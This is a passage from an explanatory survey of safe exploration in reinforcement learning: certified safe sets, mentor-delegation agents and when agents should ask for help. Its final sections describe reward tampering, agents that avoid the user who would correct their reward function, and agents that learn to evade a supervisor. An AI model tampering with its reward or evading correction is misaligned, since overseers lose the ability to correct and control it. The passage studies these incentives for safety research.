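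The accompanying Mars test used a 120-by-70-metre area with a crater and a hill too steep to climb. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable ground without attempting an unsafe move. A rover that could plan a way back but ignored steepness tried to cross the crater's edge. Another rover always measured the most uncertain safe place, even if the reading could not expand the set of places known to be safe. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

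The test used much narrower safety margins than the theorem requires. For a 5 percent chance of failure, the theorem's formula gives margins of roughly 90 standard deviations even at the first measurement, if the term for how much the agent can learn is as low as 1. The experiment used about 1.4 standard deviations. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, the true value falls below a lower limit with that margin about 8 percent of the time. The test is therefore evidence that the procedure can work with practical margins, but the proof does not cover them.

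### How far the safe region can grow

The corridor rover stopped because it could not find out enough about the ground ahead, whether or not that ground was safe. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) ask where this limit lies in general for an agent that knows which states are forbidden but is unsure where its actions lead.

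Safe equilibrium exploration keeps a list of possible next states for each state and action. It finds the largest zone in which the agent can remain forever without a violation, whichever of those possibilities are real. The agent tries every action in that zone. It then uses the smoothness limit to rule out possibilities elsewhere that would require an action's effects to change too sharply between neighbouring states. Better predictions enlarge the zone, which provides more data. The process ends at an equilibrium, where the zone is as large as the model allows and more data from it would not improve the model.

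The final zone may still be smaller than the true safe zone. An agent that expands its zone through the boundary will usually miss a safe region that lies beyond dangerous states, unless someone restarts it there. Computing the best possible model is also NP-hard, so the practical version rules out only some of the impossible transitions and may stop early.

How far the agent gets depends heavily on the smoothness limit. In one test, the agent controlled an object's acceleration and had to keep its position and speed within bounds. The correct limit was 1.73.

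| Assumed limit | Rounds before stopping | Share of the truly safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the limit by 10 percent added only two rounds, but overestimating it by 16 percent ended exploration almost at once. Initial knowledge had a similar threshold. An agent that knew the exact effects of small actions within one unit of the centre found 0.44 percent of the zone, while one that knew them within two units found all of it.

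The method found 52 percent of the safe zone for a swinging pendulum and 96 percent for a unicycle steering around an obstacle. None of the three tests had any violations, but all of them used small grids. Yang and colleagues also assume that the system can start in any state, which is harder to arrange outside a laboratory, for example on Mars.

### Mapping first or heading for the goal

SafeMDP identifies safe places but doesn't specify what the agent should do there. CoLSAFE-MDP, the algorithm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, adds a second phase for this. It first expands the certified set much as SafeMDP does, until its uncertainty within the set is below a chosen limit. It then pursues reward inside the set, treating places with uncertain rewards as attractive. The agent is optimistic only about the rewards of places it has already certified,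 unlike the ordinary explorers whose optimism led them into craters.

CoLSAFE-MDP also replaces the Gaussian process with a local average of nearby readings. A standard Gaussian process needs about a thousand times as much computation for ten times as many readings, while a local average takes the same small amount of computation for each new reading. In the Mars test, exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP, an earlier algorithm based on Gaussian processes. CoLSAFE-MDP's final policy earned a mean reward of 0.98, compared with 0.57 for SNO-MDP's.

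The reported numbers of certified states, 1,979 and 674, are harder to interpret, since a 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 cells. SNO-MDP also used a rule that ends expansion early if the best route seems to lie inside the safe set, which explains part of the gap. CoLSAFE-MDP needs more steps than SNO-MDP, and its averaging leaves an error that extra readings can't remove. With the test's settings, its theorem can guarantee only that the return is within 16 of the best possible, where a reward of 1 at every step would add up to 100.

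Mapping everything first is wasteful if the goal is close by. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, describe an agent that ranks the places it can't yet certify as safe by how near they are to its goal. It then takes readings at certified places, choosing readings that could show whether the highest-ranked places are safe. A rover using this method would not map the ground behind it if that ground didn't affect the route to the outcrop.

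SafeMDP assumes that a move always ends where the agent intended, but a rover on sand may slide into the next square. Shinde and colleagues therefore allow a move only if every place it might end is safe and has a way back. Returning may take several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.35 and the rover stays on safe ground when it fails, it will eventually get back, and the chance of ten failures in a row is about 1.3 percent.

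In 80 simulated trials, each move went where the agent intended with probability 0.35 and otherwise veered off diagonally. The new method reached the goal every time without violating safety. An earlier method that checked each intended step but ignored the randomness reached the goal in 35 percent of trials and violated safety in the other 65 percent.

A version for continuous spaces gives up the guaranteed return and uses approximate safety limits. In 425 runs, it reached the goal in 70 percent and violated safety in 7 percent. Shinde and colleagues tried a variant that shrinks its safety margin by 1 percent, down to a fixed minimum, whenever it finds nowhere useful to go. This variant reached the goal in 88 percent of runs and violated safety in 10 percent.

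Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a violation is. Suppose again that reaching the goal is worth 1 and a run that ends with neither success nor violation is worth 0.3. If a violation is worth −4, the strict version has an expected value of 0.499 and the relaxed one 0.494, which is practically the same. The relaxed version is better only if a violation is worth more than about −3.8.

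### Falling back on a cautious policy, or declining to act

An agent can also start from a policy known to be safe. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give the agent a conservative policy trained in a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent try to improve on that policy as long as it can still safely switch back to it.

The agent has a budget $d$ for its expected total cost. Before each action it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what would follow if it took the action and then used the conservative policy for the rest of the run. With discounting, the test is

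$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost before step $t$ and $Q$ is the pessimistic estimate. Ignore discounting and take a budget of 10. If the agent has used 6 and the estimate is 3, it goes ahead. If the estimate is 5, it switches to the conservative policy without taking the action. It can still afford to switch, because its previous action passed the same test.

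SOOPER does its riskier experimenting inside a learned model of the world. A simulated run ends whenever the agent would have had to fall back on the conservative policy, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from that point. Training in the model therefore teaches the agent to avoid situations that force it to fall back, provided that avoiding them brings more reward. A bonus for visiting uncertain places encourages it to collect data that will later let it explore further.

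Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every training run stays within the expected budget. They also limit the total reward lost during learning, whereas a method that maps first and seeks reward afterwards may earn very little while mapping. On a real remote-controlled car that had to get past three tyre obstacles, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of its conservative policy and stayed within the budget throughout.

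This is a limit on average cost, so it does not certify each state as safe the way SafeMDP does. It suits a model car that can hit a tyre and start again. The proof also assumes that the agent begins a fresh run after each episode, which a rover on Mars cannot do. Wendl and colleagues leave learning in a single unbroken run for future work.

The simplest fallback is to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that receives a series of inputs and, for each one, either commits by running an existing policy or abstains and gets a reward of 0. The reward for committing has an upper limit but no lower limit. It changes gradually between similar inputs, so a bad result on one input suggests that committing is also risky on those near it. If the reward can change by at most 1 per unit of distance and committing on one input earned −3, committing must also lose on every input less than 3 units away.

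Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains on inputs outside a trusted region. Within the region, it commits unless its evidence shows that committing would do harm. SafeMDP instead avoids a place until it has evidence that the place is safe. The first agent therefore takes some losses while it learns, but rewards change gradually, so its losses within a region of limited size are limited. Liaw and Plaut prove that its average regret per round goes to zero when the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

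Independence means that the agent's current choice doesn't affect which inputs arrive later, so the agent can't trap itself. A rover can. It can decline to enter the hollow, but if it declines to act once it is halfway down, it stays on the slope, so abstaining is safe only where the agent can stop without harm.

### When the starting assumptions are wrong

Overestimating how fast safety can change makes the agent too cautious, while underestimating it is dangerous. If the corridor rover assumed that safety changed by at most 0.2 per cell, it would use its first reading to certify every cell up to cell 5, where safety may be −0.3. Measuring at cell 4 would reveal the mistake, because safety falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over two cells, twice the assumed maximum rate. But the rover has no particular reason to stop and measure there before driving onto cell 5, which it has already certified.

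When the true limit is unknown, Yang and colleagues recommend starting with an overestimate and lowering it until exploration makes progress, without going below the true value. But exploration also makes progress when the estimate is too low, so progress doesn't confirm that the estimate is still high enough. They suggest estimating the limit statistically from recorded data, which helps if the data include the steepest changes. Data from a flat plain, for example, may not show how sharply the ground drops at the edge of a crater.

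A false initial safe set can cause harm before the agent has learned anything. SafeMDP and CoLSAFE-MDP both assume, on the designers' word, that every state in this set has a safety value of at least $h$. The safety proof for CoLSAFE-MDP then uses earlier states to certify each new one. If cell 1 is in the initial set but is actually soft sand, the rover can drive onto it without checking. A reading there would contradict the assumed value, and neither algorithm handles that contradiction. SOOPER has a similar weakness because its guarantee requires the conservative policy to be safe in the real world as well as in the simulator.

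These algorithms also assume that safe places stay safe. SafeMDP combines each new confidence interval with all the earlier ones so that the certified set never shrinks. If wind later buries cell 2 in loose sand, the algorithm still treats the cell as safe because of the old reading of 0.9. One remedy would be to let readings expire. If safety could fall by up to 0.05 a day, the reading at cell 2 would certify that cell for 18 days but cell 4 for only two. The rover would have to keep going back to measure, and it could rely on a route home only while all the readings used to certify that route were still valid.

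Shinde and colleagues faced a version of this problem with a robot arm that has to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping them too far. Each push moves the containers and changes which positions are safe. Recording the arm's position relative to each container keeps old readings useful, since a container tips much the same way wherever it stands on the table. But the set of safe positions can still shrink as the containers move, and the arm may lose its guaranteed way back. In 55 simulated trials, the arm reached the far side in 82 percent and tipped a container too far in 4 percent. When the researchers had the method assume slightly more randomness, the arm reached the far side in 76 percent and never tipped a container too far.

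## Asking a mentor before taking an unfamiliar action

The corridor rover stopped at cell 4 because no reading it could take would rule out danger at cell 5. A mentor who already knew the ground could show it what to do. In the Heaven or Hell problem, if a mentor knows which action leads to Heaven, the agent can let the mentor choose and never has to try the other action.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that people already have the knowledge a mentor needs for any task a person can do. Much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to specify formally, so it may be easier to have a person take over when the agent asks.

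An agent that always asked its mentor what to do would be exactly as safe as the mentor, but it would take up all of the mentor's time and could never outperform them, so the hard part is deciding when to ask.

### Taking only actions the mentor might take

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses. Each describes a Markov decision process with finitely many states and how the mentor would behave in it. At each step the agent either acts for itself or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor chooses the action, and the agent observes both the choice and the result.

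The mentor must never take an action that reduces what the agent can achieve in the long run, and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with a probability above some minimum $q$. Kosoy calls such a mentor "sane". This can be a low standard, since a mentor who acts at random is sane in an environment without traps.

It follows that any action a sane mentor might take is free of traps, and the algorithm relies on this:

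1. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and plans to follow the best policy for it for a fixed number of steps, much as in Thompson sampling.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would have some chance of taking that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the agent takes the action. If not, it delegates.
3. It updates its probabilities, using the mentor's choice as evidence, and deletes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\theta$.

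Suppose a rover comes to a fork. Under one hypothesis, the left branch leads to the outcrop and the right branch into a pit. Under the other, it is the reverse. Under either hypothesis, the mentor takes the good branch half the time and otherwise waits. For each branch, there is a hypothesis under which the mentor would never take it, so the rover can't take either branch on its own and delegates to the mentor. If the mentor takes a branch, only one hypothesis remains, and the rover can take that branch without the mentor from then on. If the mentor waits, the rover learns nothing and delegates again, but the chance of ten waits in a row is below 0.1 percent.

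The agent delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so it can expect to learn something each time. Its initial uncertainty is $\ln N$, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of $\ln N/(\theta q)$.

Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, even though the mentor may be far from optimal. Regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations as the horizon to the power 1/4, where the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the number of steps over which future rewards matter. Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000 and only about 32 delegations. But the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions and a mentor who takes the best action a tenth of the time, the regret bound does not rule out losing everything unless the horizon exceeds about 32 million steps, even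 with the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1.

The agent can still enter a trap because it may delete the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most about $\theta N$. It deletes unlikely hypotheses so that it can take calculated risks. Otherwise, even a very improbable hypothesis could force it to delegate.

### Asking when there is much to learn

Kosoy's check works state by state, so it doesn't help in a world that never returns to the same state. Cohen and colleagues wanted an agent that could act in any computable environment, the class covered by their theorem about destruction and incapacitation. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by handing control to a mentor. Otherwise, it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs.

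Mentee has a probability for each possible environment and for each policy the mentor might be following. It calculates how much it would expect to learn about both if the mentor took over for $m$ steps. Its probability of deferring is

$$\beta = \sum_{m\ge 1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} \Bigl[\, q_{m,0} + q_{m,1} + \cdots + q_{m,m-1} \Bigr], \qquad q_{m,k} = \min\bigl(\eta V_{m,k}/m,\; 1\bigr)$$

where $V_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps of mentoring, and $\eta$ is a constant. The weights add up to 1, and half of the total weight goes to a single step of mentoring. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and Mentee expects to gain 2 bits from that step, this term adds 10 percentage points to the probability of deferring. The sum includes earlier estimates so that the mentor has some chance of staying in control for all $m$ steps.

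Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to its mentor goes to zero and that, in the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. The probability falls because, as with Inq, there is only a finite amount to learn. Once little is left to learn from the mentor, Mentee can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn, so it would change its own policy if that policy consistently earned less.

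This result compares Mentee with what the mentor could achieve from Mentee's current position, so a Mentee that has fallen into a trap still meets the standard if the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. When Mentee acts for itself, it may generalize badly and destroy itself. Mentee decides whether to defer based on how much it expects to learn, so it may ask because it has a large gap in its knowledge, but not simply because the next step is dangerous.

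Mentee was tested on the 10-by-10 grid where Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq had explored until they fell into traps. The mentor knew where every trap was and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the other three agents and more than its mentor, and it deferred to the mentor in only 6.7 percent of steps. It might have earned more, but the mentor sometimes led it away from a source of reward and it was slow to return. The experiment shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task, but it doesn't test a mentor who misses a trap.

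### Asking when the state is unfamiliar

A robot in the real world never sees exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues therefore describe each state by $n$ numbers, treat it as a point in $n$-dimensional space, and let the agent apply what it has learned at nearby points. Let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action in state $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe there. *Local generalization* is the assumption that, for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

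$$\bigl|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

If the agent is in state $s$ and copies what the mentor did in $s'$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most $L$ times the distance between the states. SafeMDP requires knowing how fast safety can change, but this agent doesn't need $L$ and only has to measure its distance from earlier states.

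Regret is again the gap in performance between the agent and a mentor who starts from the same state and chooses its own actions. Over $T$ steps, both the agent's regret and its number of queries to the mentor should be *sublinear*, meaning that the average of each per step goes to zero as $T$ grows. The agent thus asks less and less often and gradually becomes self-sufficient. Either target alone would be trivial, because an agent that always asks has no regret and one that never asks makes no queries.

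At each step, a learning program predicts what the mentor would do. The agent then looks for the nearest earlier state where it asked for help because the state was unfamiliar and the mentor took the predicted action. If that state is more than $\varepsilon$ away from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. The agent also asks at some randomly chosen steps to train the predictor.

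The proof that this meets both targets uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts from ordinary prediction, where someone tells the learner the right action after every step. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, standard algorithms make at most about $\log T$ mistakes in $T$ steps. Plaut and colleagues train such an algorithm on only about $k$ of the $T$ steps, chosen at random. Its mistakes over all $T$ steps are then at most $T/k$ times the limit for $k$ steps. For a million steps in one dimension, $k$ is about 32,000, so this factor is about 32.

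In the next reduction, the agent also asks for help in unfamiliar states. It can now make a mistake only if the mentor chose the same action in a state within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one, so each mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of catastrophe. In the same example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, so 32 mistakes add at most $0.032L$ in total, leaving out logarithms and constants. This total goes to zero as the horizon $T$ grows, because Plaut and colleagues choose $k$ and $\varepsilon$ to suit $T$.

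The last reduction goes from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward without changing the algorithm. The agent can fall behind the mentor by reaching worse states or by acting worse in the states it reaches. The proof in effect counts an action as a catastrophe if it takes the agent somewhere the mentor's action would not have led. One such departure can lose the agent at most the reward from all the remaining steps. The regret is therefore at most $T+1$ times the total added chance of catastrophe, or about $32{,}000L$ in the example.

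In general, the limits on both regret and queries grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. For a million steps, this gives:

| Dimensions $n$ | Distance $\varepsilon$ beyond which the agent asks | Scale of both regret and queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 934,000 |

The figures rise because the agent needs examples from every part of the space, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At ten dimensions, the guarantee allows the agent to ask at more than half of all steps, and a camera image has thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of queries.

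The limit on the complexity of the mentor's policy is also essential. In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues proved that without it, any agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They divide a line into many short sections and let the safe action in each be independent of all the others. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 queries and $L = 1$, at least 9,000 sections never get a query, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong on roughly 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess has a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe on average, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe on all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

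The three constructions guarantee quite different things:

| | Kosoy's agent | Mentee | Agent of Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | A finite list of finite MDPs | All computable environments | MDPs with infinitely many states, given local generalization |
| What the mentor must be like | Avoids traps and sometimes takes the best action | Follows a policy that Mentee considers possible | Follows a policy from a known class of limited complexity |
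| When the agent asks | Some remaining hypothesis gives the mentor no chance of taking the planned action | At random, more often when it expects to learn more | It has no nearby example of the mentor taking the planned action |
| What the result compares it with | The optimal policy, from the start | The mentor, from Mentee's current position, in the limit | The mentor, from the same start, over $T$ steps |

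Only Kosoy's result guarantees that the agent will come close to the best possible performance. This is possible because the mentor sometimes demonstrates the best action, and the agent works out which of the safe actions that is. Mentee may also outperform its mentor, as it did on the grid, but its theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### When the mentor is wrong or similarity misleads

A mentor who takes control of the rover can also drive it into a pit. If a mentor makes a fatal mistake once in 100,000 decisions, the chance of at least one such mistake is 27 percent over 32,000 queries and more than 99 percent over 534,000. Low regret does not rule out a catastrophe, because the same mentor making all million decisions would almost certainly cause one too. Plaut and colleagues reply that dangerous applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if nobody can provide one,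 it may be better to avoid the application. They add that their bounds still limit how quickly an agent with a worse mentor becomes unsafe.

All three constructions also assume that the mentor takes over at once. A rover on Mars would wait at least several minutes for an answer from Earth, which is harmless on firm ground but not if the rover is already sliding. Asking is a form of inspection, so the earlier calculations for slow and unreliable inspections apply to it.

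*CAPTURE* (2026) derives a rule for a related case, where a language-model agent must decide whether a user's preferences have really changed or someone has planted false information in its memory. The agent should ask when its own chance of error is greater than the penalty for asking plus the answerer's error rate. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and 0.05 for asking, and the answerer is wrong 10 percent of the time, the agent should ask only when it is more than 15 percent likely to be wrong on its own. The rule applies only if the answerer is equally likely to err in either direction. A mentor who faces a new kind of danger does not meet this condition, because someone who fails to recognize the danger will approve bad slopes much more often than they reject good ones.

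Cohen and colleagues offer a partial answer to that problem. In some earlier methods, the mentor watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. The researchers agree that this is better if the mentor can recognize every danger, since it interferes less with the agent. But a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without knowing that it is dangerous. Such a mentor is safe when in control but would not know to step in when the agent tried the same sequence. This supports letting the mentor explore, but it doesn't protect Mentee when it acts for itself, and the mentor's example gives Mentee no direct evidence about what the sequence would do.

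Plaut and colleagues' agent depends on recognizing unfamiliar states. Soft soil under a firm crust looks much like firm ground, so a rover that compares photographs would find a close match and drive on without asking. Plaut and colleagues give a similar case from medicine. If the risk of cancer jumped abruptly for spots larger than 3 mm on an X-ray, treating a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot as nearly the same would be a mistake. They reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the description. They concede that measuring these distances perfectly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

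In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking a mentor for help improves an agent's performance in the video game CoinRun. The agent is supposed to collect a coin, but it can learn a different goal that coincides with this one during training. Asking for help consistently improved the agent's results. However, when the agent used its internal state to decide whether to ask, it asked only after it had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin. If so, two situations that differed only in the coin's position would look the same to the agent, and it would have no reason to ask.

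The mentor's policy is also fixed in all three constructions, which excludes an agent that can influence what its mentor tells it.

### Asking for rescue and asking for clarification

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) built an early practical version for simulated robots that can knock an object out of reach or flip onto their backs. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognize states from which the robot can't recover. When the classifier estimates the chance of recovery at below 50 percent, the robot asks a person to reset it. PAINT also assigns irreversible states a lower value than any the robot could get elsewhere, so the robot learns to avoid them.

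During the reset, the person labels past states as reversible or irreversible. Once a robot is stuck it stays stuck, so they only have to find when it got stuck. They check the state in the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains that moment, and so on. A run of 1,000 states takes about ten checks. In a maze with trenches, 3,260 labels were enough to cover 200,000 states.

On two object-handling tasks, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. It needed about 750 for a simulated running robot. Xie and colleagues warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, classifier errors could considerably delay the next request for help. They left tests on real robots for future work.

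PAINT asks for help after the damage is done, whereas the three theoretical agents are meant to ask beforehand. Asking afterwards makes sense when a person can undo the damage, for example by putting a fallen mug back on the table, but nobody could go to Mars to free the Spirit rover when it got stuck.

More recent work has studied when coding agents should ask a user what an unclear request means. The danger here is usually wasted work, but the agent again has to decide whether an answer is worth the interruption. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant questions that users can answer scored 36.8 percent on software tasks, about the same as GPT-5, while asking 3.0 questions per task compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Additional questions often failed to help and sometimes made results worse, because the answers filled the agent's context with irrelevant information.

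The method in *CONTRA* (2026) applies the value-of-information test almost directly by looking for questions whose answers would change the code. With coding agents built on four models, it achieved the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask on 84 percent of all instructions, vague and clear. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in accuracy, so how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it chooses when to ask.

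Some of these tests make asking easier than it would be in practice. *ClarEval* (2026) makes clear programming problems ambiguous by removing conditions or replacing precise terms with vague ones, but it also prompts the agent to ask if anything is unclear. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the agent is instructed to ask about critical details and can't start writing the software until it has finished asking. A simulated client answers from the complete requirements, and a supervising program checks each reply before the agent sees it. These set-ups test whether an agent asks good questions when told to, with a mentor who is nearly always right. They provide little evidence about whether an agent would stop to ask unprompted before an action it couldn't undo.

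## When the agent can influence its own reward process

The mentors discussed so far could be wrong, but the agent could not influence what they told it. In practice it may be able to, because the program that computes its reward, the sensors that supply the program with data, and the people who often correct the program are all part of the world in which the agent acts.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the *observed reward*, the number the agent actually receives, from the *intended reward*, the number it would receive if the process worked as its designers meant. Let $\theta_t$ stand for the settings of the reward program at step $t$ and $\theta_*$ for the settings the designers intended. In state $S_t$ the two rewards are

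$$\text{observed: } R(S_t;\theta_t) \qquad\quad \text{intended: } R(S_t;\theta_*)$$

The agent tampers with its reward if it breaks a condition that the designers were relying on to keep the reward it receives in line with the reward they intended. It can change the *reward function*, the program that turns information about the state into a number. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. The agent can also change the *feedback* that trains or updates the reward function, by replacing the manufacturer's update with its own or by avoiding the person who would correct it. Finally, it can change the *inputs* to the reward function. A self-driving car could exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination without going there.

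Exploiting a badly written rule is different from tampering. If designers want a rover to cover ground but reward it for turning its wheels, it can earn reward by spinning them in the sand. The program, its settings and the wheel counter all work as the designers meant, so the rover has not tampered with anything. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, point out that a bad rule needs rewriting, while tampering calls for a design in which the agent does not control its own reward signal.

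The boundary between tampering with inputs and exploiting the reward rule is not always sharp. A car that fakes its position also exploits a rule that relies on the GPS receiver, and Everitt and colleagues count input tampering as a special case of exploiting the rule. Whether something is tampering also depends on what the designers intended. A rover normally changes its camera's view by turning its head, but taping a picture over the lens would be tampering. A Markov decision process doesn't contain this distinction, so someone has to specify which part of the world is the reward process and what the agent may do to it.

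### When tampering gains more than the task

Africa and Ting consider an agent that maximizes observed reward, with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose a tampering action always brings an observed reward of 1, and no honest action brings more than $r$ on average, where $r$ is less than 1. They prove that tampering is then the best action in every state, whatever the agent's discount rate. It gains at least $1-r$ immediately over any honest action and gives up nothing later, because the agent can tamper again at the next step. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has a similar result for an action that permanently fixes the reward above any genuine one. The agent takes that action whatever it believes about the rest of the world.

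The first proof assumes that tampering is always available and takes no preparation. Suppose instead that the agent has to prepare for $k$ steps without any reward, and then receives 1 forever. This beats honest work at $r$ per step if

$$\gamma^k > r$$

With $r = 0.9$, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would spend up to 10 steps preparing to tamper, and one with a discount factor of 0.95 would spend only 2. A short-sighted agent therefore has less reason to tamper, as it had less reason to avoid traps. An agent that is bad at its task has more to gain from tampering. With $r = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, up to 68 steps of preparation are worthwhile.

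### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

Designers would like to know whether an agent has a reason to tamper before they build it. A *causal influence diagram* can help. It shows the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles, with arrows from causes to effects. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. For a rover with a changeable reward program, the diagram includes these two paths:

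$$\text{action} \to \text{state of the world} \to \text{reward} \qquad \text{action} \to \text{reward settings} \to \text{reward}$$

The designers want the agent to earn its reward by the first path. The second allows it to tamper.

An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would raise its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that in a single-decision problem, a diagram allows an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a directed path from the decision to the reward. Choosing a policy once and for all counts as a single decision.

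One example is a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the program may have a reason to manipulate those opinions. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Its reward would then no longer depend on the user's later opinions. This works only if the model accurately predicts what the user would have clicked on with their original preferences.

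A path in a diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but the incentive may not exist. For example, if a reward program already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it. If there is no path, there is no incentive, but the program could still change opinions as a side effect. The diagrams also don't measure how strong an incentive is, and their accuracy depends on how well the designers know what causes what.

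*MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to compare two ways of training an agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can affect every later state and reward, so the agent may have a reason to control all of them. *MONA* proposes an agent that looks only a short way ahead and also earns reward for an overseer's approval of its actions. This removes the agent's reason to control anything beyond its horizon, but it may still have a reason to influence the approval.

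### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare designs in a small grid world where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two parameters set the reward for each rock and each diamond in that area. The user wants diamonds, so the intended values are +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock, but by mistake, the agent starts with the opposite values. The user corrects the values if the agent walks past. The agent can also switch either value itself by stepping on a special tile.

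Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, with room for all three in the goal area. The last two columns give the reward per step once the agent has finished moving things.

| What the agent maximizes | What it does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever reward arrives | Sets both values to +1 and gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Reward by its current function, planning for later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks | 2 | −2 |
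| Reward by its current function, ignoring later changes | Walks past the user, who corrects it, and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| The intended reward, which it has to learn | Visits the user first, then gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The first agent is a standard one. At step $k$ it adds up $R(S_t;\theta_t)$ over future steps, so it gains by changing the later settings $\theta_t$. The next two agents instead add up

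$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_k)$$

which scores the whole future by the settings in force now. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimization*, and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that can rewrite their own programs. It removes the direct gain from tampering, as in the earlier case of the rover that judged a software change by its present goal.

If the user changes the reward function, the agent will choose its later actions by the new one. It may push rocks into the goal area for a while and then push them out again. An agent that plans for this change foresees that meeting the user would lead it to stop gathering rocks, so it protects its current reward function. An agent that ignores the change plans as if it would always go on gathering rocks, and therefore has no reason to avoid the user. In this grid, its path leads past the user, who corrects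 it. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks.

These designs correspond to the rover's three strategies. The standard agent and the one that ignores later changes both *act*, pursuing their objectives directly. The agent that plans for changes *secures* its reward function, as the rover secures its wheels. The agent that has to learn the intended reward *inspects* first. Securing leads to the worst result here only because the initial settings are wrong. If they were right and an accident might corrupt them, the agent that protected them would do best.

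The learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent a designer gets. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied a related case in which something replaces the agent's chosen action with another. Suppose a short route is worth 10, but a supervisor stops the rover half the time, leaving it with nothing. A long route without a supervisor is worth 8. A method that searches for the policy with the highest total reward averages only 5 on the short route, so it learns to take the long one and evade the supervisor. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values each state by the best action there, as if the agent could always carry that action out, so it values the short route at 10 despite the supervisor.

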